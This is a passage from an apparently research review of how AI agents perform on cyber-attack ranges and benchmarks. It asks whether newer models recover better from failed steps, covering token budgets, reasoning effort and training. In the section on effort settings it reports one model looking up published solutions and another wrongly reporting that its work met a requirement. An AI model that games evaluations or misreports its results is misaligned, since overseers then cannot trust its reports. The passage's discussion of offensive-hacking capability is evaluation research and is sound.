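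Still, the description doesn't establish that the Astra models recover from a larger share of their failed steps. The earlier ranges had planted weaknesses, so an agent could finish them with known methods and had less reason to run experiments. Older models may have had some of this ability but no chance to use it. Sol's failed runs would help test this. If Sol also formed hypotheses and repaired tools but never found a way through, persistence and recovery can't be what separated it from its successors.

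Run times also hint at recovery from failed steps. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The median run took almost three times as long. The model, network and goal were the same, so the slower runs must have taken a longer route or spent more time on things that didn't work. Since they all succeeded, at least some of them probably include recoveries from substantial dead ends. The difference in run times between the two Astra models is harder to interpret. GPT-6.2 Astra may have failed less often or abandoned its mistakes sooner, but it may also just produce text faster, which would shorten the runs without any change in behaviour.

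AISI lists several caveats. It had disabled the models' safeguards, so the results don't show what a member of the public could do with these models. The network's machines had automatic protection, but no person or AI was watching for the attack and responding. AISI had turned off some Windows protections that didn't work well in the simulation, and the systems lacked the security updates released from September 2026 onwards. The network was also small and had no cloud services, which is unusual for a company today.

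A mistake in the configuration of the Zero Energy network let the agents reach protected internal systems from the start, so they skipped the stage of taking over the machines on the outside. Zero Energy is a demanding test of breaking into well-protected systems, but it required fewer linked steps than AISI intended.

Sol had almost finished a 32-step attack in The Last Ones, so it could already keep a long sequence going. Zero Energy also required it to find weaknesses that nobody had planted, which seems the likelier reason it failed there. Another possible explanation is that stronger defences block more of the agent's attempts, so each step requires more recovery. The success counts fit either explanation, though the first needs fewer assumptions.

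### Irregular's comparison of GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra

Irregular tested Sol and GPT-6 Astra on long scenarios, on short single-skill tasks and on real software and hardware, which allows a comparison that AISI's ranges don't. By this time, Irregular had changed its view of what models could do. In *Introducing SOLVE+*, a post about scoring the difficulty of long scenarios, Irregular writes that models can now chain single tasks into full operations, and cites a group of AI agents that kept up an intrusion for several days.

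The last column of the table shows the share of Sol's failures that disappeared with Astra.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Reduction in failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| CyScenarioBench, long scenarios | 27% | 59% | 44% |
| Single network tasks | 94% | 100% | 100% |
| Single tasks in finding and exploiting flaws | 85% | 100% | 100% |
| Single tasks in avoiding detection | 51% | 52% | 2% |
| FrontierCyber, 226 real-system challenges | 15% | 38% | 27% |

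Irregular found that Astra succeeded at least once in 9 of the 10 long scenarios, including one that no OpenAI model had solved before. GPT-5.3-Codex had solved none of the CyScenarioBench scenarios in February 2026, so OpenAI's models improved quickly.

Astra gained 32 points on long scenarios and 6 points on single network tasks. One possible explanation is that it mainly got better at linking steps and recovering between them. CyScenarioBench is designed to test recovery from intermediate failures, but two other explanations also fit these results.

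#### A ceiling on the easier tasks

Sol solved 94% of the short network tasks and Astra solved 100%, so Astra gained the full 6 points available. Measured by the share of Sol's failures it eliminated, Astra improved more on these tasks than on the long scenarios.

Scores on long scenarios can rise sharply even if agents get no better at linking steps. If a scenario has 21 steps and failing any one of them ends the attempt, an agent that gets each step right 94% of the time will finish 27% of such scenarios. An agent that gets each step right 97.5% of the time will finish 59%. Sol and Astra had these same scenario scores, 27% and 59%, but in this example they would differ by only 3.5 points on a test of single tasks. The number 21 is only an illustration, and Irregular's single tasks aren't the steps of its scenarios. Even so, the contrast between a 32-point difference on scenarios and a 6-point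 difference on single tasks isn't enough to show that linking improved.

The same scores do show that something beyond these single skills still limits Astra. It solved the short network tasks and the flaw-finding tasks every time but failed 41% of the long scenarios. Poor recovery may be part of the reason. Detection may also contribute, because some scenarios contain monitoring that reacts to the attacker, and Astra was hardly better than Sol at avoiding notice. The steps inside the scenarios may also be harder than the single tasks. These results are evidence that long attacks remain difficult, but they don't measure how much better models have become at recovering during them.

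Both models failed about half of the tasks on avoiding detection. These tasks left room for improvement, but Astra scored about the same as the other model, so its gains were broad but not universal. The similar scores are only weak evidence against better recovery, though, since an agent often can't undo an alarm.

#### Better discovery of weaknesses

The second rival explanation is that Astra finds more ways in. FrontierCyber uses current, off-the-shelf software and hardware, with no planted weakness or prepared route. Astra solved 86 of its 226 challenges, and Sol solved 34. Astra also found and exploited several previously unknown flaws that Sol missed, including some in widely used software and mobile devices.

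An agent with that advantage would do better in long scenarios even if it were no better at recovering. Astra would find a next step where Sol found none, and could continue the attack. Agents have to search systematically for weaknesses in Irregular's simulated networks, so discovery should matter there. The size of the gain also roughly fits this explanation, since Astra's success rate was about 2.5 times Sol's on FrontierCyber and 2.2 times Sol's on CyScenarioBench.

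The difficulty levels don't clearly favour either explanation. Sol solved 14% of the easy challenges, 15% of the medium ones and 17% of the hard ones, while Astra solved 63%, 30% and 39%. Neither solved any in the highest category, Elite. Astra gained most on the challenges that Irregular had predicted would be easy, which might mean that it completes manageable work more reliably rather than recovering better from serious problems. But both models did slightly better on the hard challenges than on the medium ones, so the predictions were rough.

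Discovery and recovery are also hard to separate. Looking for an unknown flaw mostly means trying ideas that turn out to be wrong, and a model that drops the wrong ones quickly will get through more of them. Part of the rise from 34 to 86 could therefore be due to better recovery. Irregular notes that Astra's successful runs would have been much cheaper than Sol's if both models cost the same per token. Either wasting fewer attempts or choosing the right idea at the outset would produce that saving.

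The two models may also have run in different harnesses. Irregular tested both on the same snapshot of FrontierCyber but doesn't say whether they had the same tools and memory. OpenAI had added searchable notes to its own harness when it introduced Astra, and such a change would help most in long scenarios.

Testers could separate these explanations by telling Sol where the weakness is at each stage and leaving it to do the rest. If Sol then finished about as many scenarios as Astra, finding weaknesses would explain most of the gain. In 2025, OpenAI gave o3 a rough plan, but that wasn't enough for it to succeed.

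These results don't establish any one explanation, and a mixture of them is the most plausible.

### Public benchmarks

Most of the evidence so far comes from tests that outsiders can't rerun because the ranges are private. *AgentCyberRange* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2026), a project from Fudan University in Shanghai, offers an open alternative. It contains 110 weaknesses in 15 real web applications, and eight simulated company networks with 156 internal machines. It splits an attack into two parts. In the first, the agent explores an exposed application and shows that it can exploit a weakness. In the second, the agent starts with a foothold inside a network and tries to spread to other machines.

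That division is useful here because starting every agent from the same foothold removes differences in how well each one breaks in, though the agents still have to find weaknesses inside the network. In *AgentCyberRange* (2026), Liu and colleagues found that the AI systems they tested differed in performance both at breaking in and at spreading through the network. Because this compares systems at one date, it doesn't show a trend across generations. Measuring a trend would require running a developer's older and newer models on the second part with the same harness.

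In *Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)* (2025), the best models scored about 70% on tests of security knowledge but only 20% to 40% in multi-step contests against an opponent. Models in autumn 2025 evidently had a good deal of security knowledge that they couldn't use over a longer attack. This agrees with Irregular's account from the same period. However, the percentages aren't on a common scale, and a security question differs from a live contest in much more than the number of steps.

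*PACEbench* progresses from single weaknesses to mixtures, chains and defended systems. The seven models it tested struggled with the complex scenarios, and none got past the defences. Zero Energy also had automatic protection, and the Astra models got through it every time. The two tests are too different to compare directly, but a benchmark graded like this would be good for retesting old and new models, since it varies attack length and defence strength separately.

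Fixed networks may not stay useful as tests for long. Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, argue that static ranges challenge AI agents less and less, and AISI is adding active defences to its own. This would make ranges better for studying recovery, because a defender who can close a route during the attack gives even a very skilled agent failed steps to deal with, much as the unstable connection did in OpenAI's scenario.

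## Experiments that give models more time to think or act

In AISI's ranges, an agent can repeat or vary a failed step until its tokens run out, so its token budget partly determines how many times it can fail and still continue. Several teams have deliberately varied the budget, some by allowing more actions and others by letting the model think longer before each action.

### Thinking longer and acting more often

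Researchers use the term "test-time compute" for both longer thinking and more actions, but the two could affect recovery in different ways. An agent that thinks longer after an error may work out the cause, while an agent allowed more actions can try something else even if it understands the error no better than before.

A token budget limits thinking and acting together. The model re-reads the conversation before every action, and this can use most of the tokens in a long attempt. If the conversation averages 50,000 tokens, 1,000 actions use about 50 million tokens, however little the model thinks. A larger token budget therefore mostly lets the model act more often. For the non-security tasks in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, AISI set separate limits of 16,000 reasoning tokens for each reply and 5 to 30 million tokens for the whole attempt.

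Even when thinking and acting have separate limits, changing the amount of one tends to change the other. *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (Sun, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on general tasks at several reasoning settings. On coding tasks that GPT-5.6-sol solved at every setting, it averaged 14.7 model calls at low effort and 28.4 at extra-high effort. Switching reasoning off can also lengthen an attempt. GPT-5.6-luna averaged 21.5 calls without reasoning and 5.4 at low effort, and cost 4.58 times as much without reasoning. It probably replaced some of the thinking with trial and error, which would mean more failed steps, but the call counts don't show how many steps failed.

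### What AISI and Irregular found

Evaluators used to assume that a larger budget would hardly change a model's score. According to AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, this was roughly true until recently, because many models stopped improving early. They had trouble keeping track of the state of a task, recovering from failures and planning far ahead, so a larger budget mostly just added cost. This is AISI's most direct statement that older models recovered poorly, but AISI doesn't support it with a count of failed steps or repairs.

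In March 2026, AISI and Irregular published an experiment that tested the assumption. Each gave some of its private hacking tasks to models released before November 2025 and to models released that month. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt, and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns (a turn is one reply from the model, usually with a command). AISI used compaction to condense conversations that grew too long for the model to read at once, and Irregular did something similar.

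Both groups of models did better with larger budgets, but the newer ones gained more and were still improving at budgets where the older models' gains had slowed. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. AISI concludes that recent models can make good use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger than those typical in the field.

A later analysis, *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, makes the difference between generations look smaller. It covers ten models from April 2025 to April 2026 on 71 of AISI's tasks, with five attempts per task. All ten were still improving at 50 million tokens, including o3, the oldest. The criterion was lenient, since a model counted as improving if its success rate was rising by at least one percentage point per tenfold increase in tokens. Still, the result suggests that the older models'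 improvement had slowed rather than stopped.

In the same analysis, newer models solved more of the tasks at least twice in five attempts, solved those tasks more consistently, and used fewer output tokens to do so. They also used fewer tokens on the tasks that every model could solve, so the difference isn't just a result of comparing different tasks. Fewer failed steps or faster repairs could equally explain the reduction.

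AISI had measured time horizons with a limit of 2.5 million tokens. In its *More compute, more capability*, raising the token limit to 50 million increases the best models' 80% time horizon from roughly 2 hours to 14 hours. For models from the past year, the upward trend in horizons is about 60% steeper at the higher limit. However, newer models did worse than their predecessors on 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the suite.

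Better recovery would explain why newer models gain more from a long attempt, and AISI observes that extra compute seems to help most where agents can check their work and correct mistakes. But newer models may also gain more because they write better summaries during compaction, and so remember more of what they have tried. AISI says it cannot precisely separate the harness's contribution from the model's, and warns that its samples are too small for precise success rates.

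### Logarithmic gains and the cost of a success

In AISI's tests, success rates rise roughly with the logarithm of the token budget, so each doubling adds about the same number of percentage points. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time at 2 million tokens and might reach 30% at 50 million. The budget grows 25-fold, or by about 4.6 doublings, so each doubling adds 25 / 4.6 ≈ 5.4 points. That gain takes 2 million extra tokens at a budget of 2 million and 16 million extra at a budget of 16 million.

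Irregular's *When Success Rates Mislead* proposes using the expected cost per success to decide when to stop paying. This is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. If an attempt costs $10 and 30% succeed, each success costs about $33. The $10 figure is realistic, as AISI's attempts with a limit of 50 million tokens cost about that much on average and always less than $60. Irregular's attempts cost from under $1 on easy tasks to nearly $100 on a few hard ones.

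AISI and Irregular both found that on hard tasks, the cost per success first falls and then rises as the budget grows. A tiny budget produces almost no successes, so the cost per success is high. With a very large budget, most of the extra actions prolong attempts in which the agent has already made a fatal error, is following a dead end or faces a problem it can't solve. The budget with the lowest cost per success is a rough guide to how long it is worth letting an agent struggle. That budget should be larger for a model that recovers better, but it should also be larger for any model on tasks that take longer.

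In *Beyond Success Rate*, Kassianik, Nelson and Singer (2026) replayed the same DeepSeek v4 Flash attempts at 39 Cybench tasks under two spending limits. Raising the limit from $0.80 to $2.10 increased the success rate from 76.1% to 86.4%, and the cost per solved task from $1.03 to $1.45. The extra successes therefore cost about $4.60 each, four and a half times as much as those under the lower limit.

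Making more tool calls also doesn't guarantee a better result. DeepSeek v4 Flash averaged 145 tool calls per attempt at the higher limit. GPT-5.5 averaged 21 and solved more tasks (94.1%) at a lower cost per success. Kassianik and colleagues didn't count failed steps, but a model that needs so few calls can't be repairing many failures. Much of GPT-5.5's lead on these tasks probably comes from getting steps right early.

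### Would restarts have done as well?

When an agent succeeds late, it is hard to tell recovery from luck. If it captures the flag after working through 10 million tokens without a result, a fresh attempt might have captured it too, just by starting in a luckier direction.

In AISI's illustration, 50 million tokens would cover one long attempt or 25 separate attempts of 2 million tokens each. The benefit of restarting depends on how the 5% success rate is spread over the tasks. If the model has a 5% chance on every task, the chance that at least one of 25 attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.95²⁵, or about 72%. If it always solves 5% of the tasks and never solves the others, restarting solves no additional tasks.

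| Chance of success within 2 million tokens | Solved after one attempt | Solved after 25 restarts |
|---|---|---|
| 5% on every task | 5% | 72% |
| One in six on 30% of tasks, zero on the rest | 5% | 30% |
| 100% on 5% of tasks, zero on the rest | 5% | 5% |

A long attempt that reaches 30% means something different in each row. In the top row, it does much worse than restarts would, which suggests that the agent gets stuck and doesn't recover. In the middle row, it does about as well as restarts, so the agent gains little from its earlier work. Carrying on achieves more than starting again only in the bottom row. A late success is therefore evidence of recovery only if long attempts beat restarts on the same tasks with the same total number of tokens.

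Even then, recovery isn't the only explanation, because some tasks take a lot of tokens without any mistakes. For each of 78 hacking tasks, AISI looked at the successful attempt that used the fewest tokens, and found that tasks that would take a human expert longer also needed more tokens. No model finished The Last Ones with fewer than 30 million tokens. Fifty restarts of 2 million tokens each would fail on that task however good the agent was, so in a fair comparison each restart must have enough tokens to solve the task directly.

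The 8% of tasks that AISI's agents solved late come close to such a comparison. With five attempts per task, the agents had presumably failed each of these tasks at least five times at the 10-million-token mark. Five failures don't rule out luck, because if each attempt of that length had a 5% chance of success, all five would fail 77% of the time. Twenty-five such attempts, which use as many tokens as five attempts of 50 million, would all fail only 28% of the time. AISI hasn't published this comparison for its hacking tasks.

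*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* compares one long attempt with ten shorter attempts that use the same total number of tokens, in fields other than hacking. On average, the models did slightly better by starting again than by continuing a single attempt. On TerminalBench, a set of command-line tasks, one attempt of 10 million tokens solved an average of 65.7% of tasks across six models, while ten attempts of 1 million tokens solved 72.0%. On a set of large coding tasks, the figures were 67.3% and 70.1%.

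Newer models gained less from restarts on all five test sets, and on TerminalBench, Claude Opus 4.6 did better with one long attempt. Newer models apparently benefit more from continuing, as one would expect if they recover better. But they also solve more tasks in one attempt, which leaves fewer for restarts to add. That can't explain why Opus 4.6 did worse when AISI divided its budget among several attempts, but some tasks may need more than 1 million tokens. With only six models, the trend is suggestive at best.

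#### Why a steady rise proves little

Liu, Mang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Slow Down*, show that restarts alone can produce a logarithmic gain. They studied open-ended problems in which every submission gets a score, such as making a program faster. Suppose one team takes the best of n independent attempts and another takes the best of m. All n + m attempts are equally likely to be the best overall, so the first team wins with probability n / (n + m), and its odds are n to m. On the Elo scale, which chess uses to rate players, these odds amount to a lead of

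400 × log₁₀(n / m)

points. Ten times as many attempts therefore always add 400 points, although no attempt learns anything from the others. Elo points aren't success rates, so the result doesn't predict AISI's curve. It does show that logarithmic improvement is no sign of recovery by itself.

The paper then compared four coding agents with this line, in sessions of up to 100 million tokens. Several agents beat the line at first, which means that building on earlier results worked better than starting again. By the largest budgets, all four had fallen below it. On one packing problem, splitting 100 million tokens into three sessions worked better than using one long session or ten short ones. If hacking agents behave the same way, their earlier work in a session helps them at first but eventually holds them back.

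A restart can also keep the lessons of the failed attempt. In *CyberGym-E2E* (2026), a test of work on real software flaws, agents retried the tasks they had failed, starting with an empty conversation and a record of what they had learned. Success rose by 5 to 7 percentage points. The paper's explanation is that a fresh start breaks repetitive cycles. Fujiwara and colleagues saw a larger gain when they gave agents their old logs, but in both studies some of the gain could have come just from having a second try.

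### Changing the reasoning setting of one model

Allowing an agent more actions gives it more chances to recover, but doesn't test whether thinking longer would help it use those chances. The best way to test this is to keep the model, tasks and action limit the same and change only the reasoning setting.

*CyberGym* (2025) reports the largest positive result. The agent receives a program's source code and a description of a known flaw, and must produce an input that triggers the flaw. Four models tried 300 of these tasks with and without extended reasoning, taking at most 100 actions in either case. GPT-5's success rate rose from 7.7% with minimal reasoning to 22.0% with high reasoning. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Sonnet 4 and Qwen3-235B improved only modestly.

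GPT-5 improved without being allowed more actions, since the limit was the same for both settings. But the test measured only final success, and thinking before writing an input can prevent mistakes as well as fix them. GPT-5 may also depend on reasoning more than the other models do, so part of its gain may come from the minimal setting having held it back. With minimal reasoning, it did much worse than Claude Sonnet 4, which scored 17.9% on the full set with no reasoning.

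Persistence after a failure seems to depend on something other than reasoning. In the same test, o4-mini often asked the user for confirmation and ended the attempt early, even though its reasoning can't be switched off. In AISI's transcripts, one model kept working while hardly using its reasoning allowance.

#### Null results

In *CT0* (Mayoral-Vilches, 2026), the company Alias Robotics tested models on 171 parts of Cybench tasks. Switching on extended reasoning changed the scores of the two largest models, Mistral Large 4 and Opus-5.5, by at most one part, or 0.6 percentage points. The agents had one attempt and five steps, which left very little room to fail, diagnose the failure and try again. Extra thinking could still have improved their first commands, but evidently it didn't. Refusals may have hidden an effect in Opus-5.5, which scored only 29.2%. Kassianik and colleagues found that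 GPT-5.6 Sol refused 91% of its Cybench attempts and Claude Fable 5 refused all of them.

Kassianik and colleagues also compared two settings of GPT-5.5 on a defensive task, in which the agent searches a company's logs to reconstruct an intrusion. With default reasoning, it earned 81.0% of the points for $56. With high reasoning, it earned 81.4% for $65 and made about 7% more tool calls. The model already answered about 90% of the questions correctly, so it had little room to improve. The exercise is old and its answers are public, which may also have raised the scores at both settings.

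At the other extreme, a task can be so hard that no amount of thinking makes a difference. In a bachelor's thesis, *Can Large Language Models reason?*, Taneva (2026) gave the small model Qwen3-32B a selection of open-ended codebreaking puzzles. The model solved none of them at any thinking budget tested. On one puzzle, a simple letter substitution, it correctly identified the type of cipher but used up its turns repeatedly calling an online translation service, although it had no network access. Its output already contained the idea it needed, and the error messages showed that its current approach couldn't work.

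Longer reasoning is also not reliably better reasoning. In *Pentest-R1* (2025), an untrained base model reasoned at length on Cybench but often went in circles and had little success. Shao and colleagues varied the maximum length of each reply, which limits visible text as well as thinking. GPT-4.1 solved 20 of 50 tasks with a limit of 4,096 tokens but only 10 with a limit of 8,192. Claude Sonnet 4 also did best at 4,096. Longer replies may have distracted the agents, though a length limit is at best a crude substitute for a setting that controls reasoning.

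#### What else changes with more effort

Studies outside security show more clearly how agents use extra reasoning. *ScrambleToolBench* (2026) reports that more reasoning reduced failed searches for the right next step. One of the two agents it compares completed 55% of episodes at low reasoning effort and all of them at high effort. In a harder variant, its completion rate rose from 10% to 90%. This is the clearest evidence that reasoning can reduce failed steps, but it may not mean that agents recover better, because an agent that searches better from the start has fewer failures to recover from.

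Sun and colleagues found that agents checked their own work more at higher settings. Claude Sonnet 5's checks per attempt rose from 6.6 to 12.3 on command-line tasks that it passed at both the lowest and highest settings, and from 4.3 to 5.5 on those that it failed at both. The additional checking often confirmed work that was already right or missed what was wrong. In one case, GPT-5.6-sol reported that its result met a requirement, but the grader found that it didn't.

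When Sun and colleagues raised GPT-5.6-sol's effort setting from high to extra high on 89 tasks, it solved five that it had failed before and failed eight that it had solved. The model made only one attempt at each task per setting, so chance could explain these changes. On coding tasks, it looked up the published solution in 75% of cases at extra-high effort, compared with 16% at low effort. Its success rate at extra-high effort fell from 77% to 59% after the researchers removed the solutions from the project history and restricted network access. Without these restrictions, some of the looked-up answers would have been mistaken for the results of careful thought.

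### Better first attempts or better recovery?

*SWE-Test* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2026), a security test, separates the two reasonably well. It gave agents the source code of real programs and asked for an input that would make the program take a particular path. The same 60 tasks came in two versions. In one, the agent had to work out the input from the code alone. In the other, it could submit candidates to a checker that reported how close each had come, and then revise them. The difference in results between the versions shows how well the agent corrects itself when it has clear feedback.

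One experiment varied the reasoning effort of a single model, GLM-5.1. Raising the effort from low to high increased its success rate from 25.0% to 38.3% with feedback (eight more tasks) and from 6.7% to 18.3% without it (seven more tasks). So extra reasoning helped almost as much when the agent had no feedback to help it recover.

The formula given earlier converts these figures into a rough recovery rate, r. If the success rate is p without feedback and p + (1 − p)r with it, then r is the share of initial failures that feedback allowed the agent to repair. The table shows r for GLM-5.1 at each setting, and for three pairs of older and newer models that Shi and colleagues ran at default effort in the same harness.

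| Model | Without feedback, p | With feedback | Implied recovery, r |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1, low effort | 6.7% | 25.0% | 20% |
| GLM-5.1, medium effort | 3.3% | 28.3% | 26% |
| GLM-5.1, high effort | 18.3% | 38.3% | 24% |
| GLM-5.1, default | 1.7% | 23.3% | 22% |
| GLM-5.2, default | 26.7% | 41.7% | 20% |
| Kimi-K2.6, default | 8.3% | 35.0% | 29% |
| Kimi-K3, default | 25.0% | 35.0% | 13% |
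| Qwen3.7-Max, default | 15.0% | 30.0% | 18% |
| Qwen3.8-Max, default | 50.0% | 55.0% | 10% |

If GLM-5.1's recovery rate had stayed at 20% from low to high effort, its better first attempts alone would have raised its score with feedback to about 34%. That accounts for nine of the 13 points it gained. The other four points amount to two or three tasks, and with one attempt per task, that difference could easily be chance.

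Extended reasoning therefore seems to raise scores in security tests, though inconsistently, and seems unlikely to be the cause of better recovery. Kraishan's comparison of reasoning and non-reasoning models and o1's results with faulty tools are consistent with this. These results don't rule out an effect of reasoning training. A model trained to reason at length may keep some of the benefit when a tester turns the reasoning setting down, and a comparison of settings would miss that benefit.

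All three newer models did much better than their predecessors without feedback, but none had a higher implied recovery rate. However, r covers only the tasks that a model fails without feedback. The tasks that a stronger model fails are harder, so its recovery rate could fall even if it had become better at correcting itself. Starting both models of a pair from the same failed input, as Dokme and colleagues did with saved errors, would remove this problem.

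## Studies of agent training and security knowledge

Shi and colleagues compared older and newer models, which differed in everything their developers had changed between releases. To isolate the effect of training, researchers can train one model further and compare it with the original. Several teams have done this for hacking tasks since 2025, all using open models with 4 to 32 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). These models are presumably much smaller than the leading commercial ones.

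### Imitation and rewards

The teams used two kinds of training. In imitation, the model learns to predict each action in records of successful attempts. In reinforcement learning, the model makes its own attempts, and training makes the actions in the high-scoring ones more likely.

A model trained to imitate successful attempts learns how to respond to errors only if the recorded attempts contain some. Otherwise, its training doesn't cover what to do when it makes an error of its own. In reinforcement learning, the model trains on its own attempts, including its errors. If it repairs an error and then captures the flag, the repair becomes more likely next time, but so does everything else it did in that attempt, including lucky guesses and pointless detours.

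Training by imitation has a similar weakness. Milner and colleagues point out that researchers select records by checking the flag, so nobody examines how the agent reached it before another model learns from the record. That model could learn shortcuts as easily as repairs.

Reinforcement learning also needs a model that sometimes succeeds. A common method compares several attempts at the same task and favours those that score above the group's average. If every attempt fails, the flag gives the model nothing to learn from. With a success rate q per attempt, a group of eight contains at least one success with probability

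1 − (1 − q)⁸

This is 57% when q is 10%, but only 8% when q is 1%. *Lightweight Yet Secure* (2026) applied reinforcement learning directly to a weak model, with 1.7 billion parameters, to teach it to write secure scripts, but stopped because the early results were so poor. The same kind of training worked well after the model had first learned the basics by imitation.

### Five experiments with a fixed base model

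*Cyber-Zero* (Zhuo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) trained models to imitate simulated attempts at capture-the-flag tasks. *Training Language Model Agents to Find Vulnerabilities with CTF-Dojo* (2025), by the same team, used real attempts. *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (Wei, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) trained a model on its own successful attempts. *Pentest-R1* and *Improving LLM Agents with Reinforcement Learning on Cryptographic CTF Challenges* (Muzsai, Imolai and Lukács, 2025) used reinforcement learning.

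| Study | Base model | Training | Test | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhuo and colleagues, Cyber-Zero | Qwen3-32B | Imitation of 9,464 simulated successes | 323 tasks from three public sets, one attempt each | 22.0% to 33.4% |
| Zhuo and colleagues, CTF-Dojo | Qwen3-32B | Imitation of 486 real successes | The same 323 tasks | 22.0% to 31.9% |
| Wei and colleagues | Qwen2.5-32B-Coder | Imitation of 33 of the model's own successes | 36 tasks from the competition used for training | Higher after moderate training |
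| *Pentest-R1* | DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | Rewards for matching experts' commands, then for results in live tasks | AutoPenBench (33 tasks) and Cybench (40), best of three attempts | 3.0% to 24.2% and 7.5% to 15.0% |
| Muzsai and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | Rewards for results in generated codebreaking tasks | New generated tasks, best of eight attempts | 35% to 88% |

All five kinds of training raised success rates, but only the Cyber-Zero study measured how agents behaved after a failure. *Pentest-R1* says its training produced "robust error self-correction" but does not count errors or repairs.

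### Fewer loops after training on mistakes

For Cyber-Zero, Zhuo and colleagues collected 6,188 solutions that competitors had published. Most of the original tasks could no longer be run, so the researchers used a language model to simulate attempts at them. One copy of the model played the competitor, and a second copy used the published solution to simulate the computer's outputs and error messages. The researchers instructed the first copy to make mistakes and fix them, and the second could give it a hint when it was stuck. The resulting records therefore contain many failed steps followed by repairs, although hints prompted some of the repairs.

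The researchers then counted how often the agents got stuck in a loop, defined as issuing the same action three times in a row. Training cut the average rate by more than half at every model size, from 46.4% to 19.2% for the 8-billion-parameter model, from 22.5% to 10.6% for the 14-billion one and from 17.4% to 7.4% for the 32-billion one.

Ending a loop isn't the same as recovering. In the smallest model, looping fell by 27 percentage points but success rose by only 10, so most of the attempts that no longer looped probably still failed. (The comparison is rough, because the loop rate leaves out attempts that ran over the length limits.)

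The most informative test compared two kinds of training records. Some were written by a model in one go, which made the attempts shorter and tidier, with few errors. The others were produced turn by turn by two copies of a model and included mistakes.

| Model | Training records | Loops, InterCode-CTF | Solved, InterCode-CTF | Loops, Cybench | Solved, Cybench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | None | 36.0% | 41.8% | 51.6% | 5.0% |
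| Qwen3-8B | Tidy | 73.5% | 25.3% | 81.6% | 0% |
| Qwen3-8B | With mistakes | 11.1% | 64.8% | 22.9% | 10.0% |
| Qwen3-14B | None | 11.1% | 60.4% | 27.8% | 12.5% |
| Qwen3-14B | Tidy | 54.9% | 34.1% | 63.6% | 7.5% |
| Qwen3-14B | With mistakes | 7.8% | 73.6% | 10.9% | 20.0% |

Both kinds of records presumably drew on the same published solutions, so they contained much the same security knowledge. The large difference in their effects is good evidence that a model's habits after an error depend on more than what it knows. It doesn't show that the mistakes in the records caused the difference, because training on the tidy records left both models worse off than no training at all, which suggests that those records had some other flaw. For example, the results may be less realistic when one model invents both the commands and the results.

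*Towards Reliable Local Security Agents* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion with a 4-billion-parameter model and a narrower kind of task, gaining administrator rights from an ordinary account on a Linux machine. The researchers compared records from agents that had seen the solution with records from agents that had to find it. The model seemed to learn more from the second kind, which the paper attributes to the exploration and recovery they contain. This explanation is plausible, but the two groups of agents also differ in other ways.

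Models can probably learn quick recoveries through imitation more easily than late ones. Cyber-Zero and CTF-Dojo both dropped records longer than 32,768 tokens, and most of the successful CTF-Dojo attempts took only 5 to 15 turns. The training data therefore contain few examples of an agent recovering after being stuck for a long time.

### What rewards changed

*Pentest-R1* compared five versions of one model. The base model solved one of the 33 AutoPenBench tasks and three of the 40 Cybench tasks, and training it to imitate expert walkthroughs changed neither score. Rewarding it for matching the experts' commands raised the scores to three and five, while rewarding it for results in live tasks raised them to three and four. Combining the two reward stages raised them to eight and six. The combination looks better than either stage alone, but on Cybench the difference is only one or two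 tasks.

The live rewards included no specific reward for recovery. The model earned a small reward for each command that worked, lost the same amount for each one that failed, and earned a much larger reward for capturing the flag. A failed command followed by a successful repair therefore earned nothing overall, while two commands that worked first time earned two small rewards. This directly encouraged the model to avoid errors, but encouraged it to repair them only indirectly, through the chance of capturing the flag.

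The other measurements are ambiguous. The fully trained model used 31% fewer tokens on Cybench than the base model, which could mean fewer failed steps or faster repairs. On AutoPenBench, it finished eight tasks instead of one, but completed only slightly more of the intermediate steps (33.4%, compared with 29.7% for the base model). This could happen if the agent had learned to get past a late obstacle, or if it took routes that the benchmark's list of steps didn't include.

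*Pentest-R1* started from a reasoning model, so its gains came on top of reasoning training. In the same study, extended reasoning by itself did not change how many Cybench tasks Qwen3-32B, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash solved.

Muzsai and colleagues tracked errors during training, which shows more clearly what changed. The share of the model's code that ran without an error rose from about 39% to 56%, mostly in the first 30 of about 250 training steps. The share of tasks it solved rose from 10% to 30%, but gradually over the whole period. The early improvement reduced technical failures, which raises p in the formula given earlier. The later progress must have come from something else, such as better choice of method or better recovery.

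Part of the change came from the model learning a more basic skill, which was to run its code. At first, it often wrote suitable code but invented the result without running it, so it couldn't notice a failed step, let alone recover from it. The researchers corrected this by penalising invented results. A leading model probably runs its code already.

Reinforcement learning isn't clearly better than imitation. *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (2026) cites a study in which Qwen3-32B was trained to imitate 1,000 walkthroughs and then completed 72.72% of AutoPenBench. This was more than twice its earlier score and three times that of *Pentest-R1*. Qwen3-32B has four times as many parameters as the *Pentest-R1* model, and the harness may also have differed. Imitation evidently can work well on this benchmark, although it produced no gain in the *Pentest-R1* comparison.

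### Training without new information

Most of these studies change habits and knowledge together, because walkthroughs and published solutions contain many security facts. Wei and colleagues avoided this by training Qwen2.5-32B-Coder on its own successful attempts. They ran the model on 54 tasks from a competition for high-school students and trained it on 33 of the successful attempts. On 36 other tasks from the same competition, the trained model did better than the original, whether it had one try or several. The training added no outside facts, so the gain must have come from the model using what it already knew more reliably.

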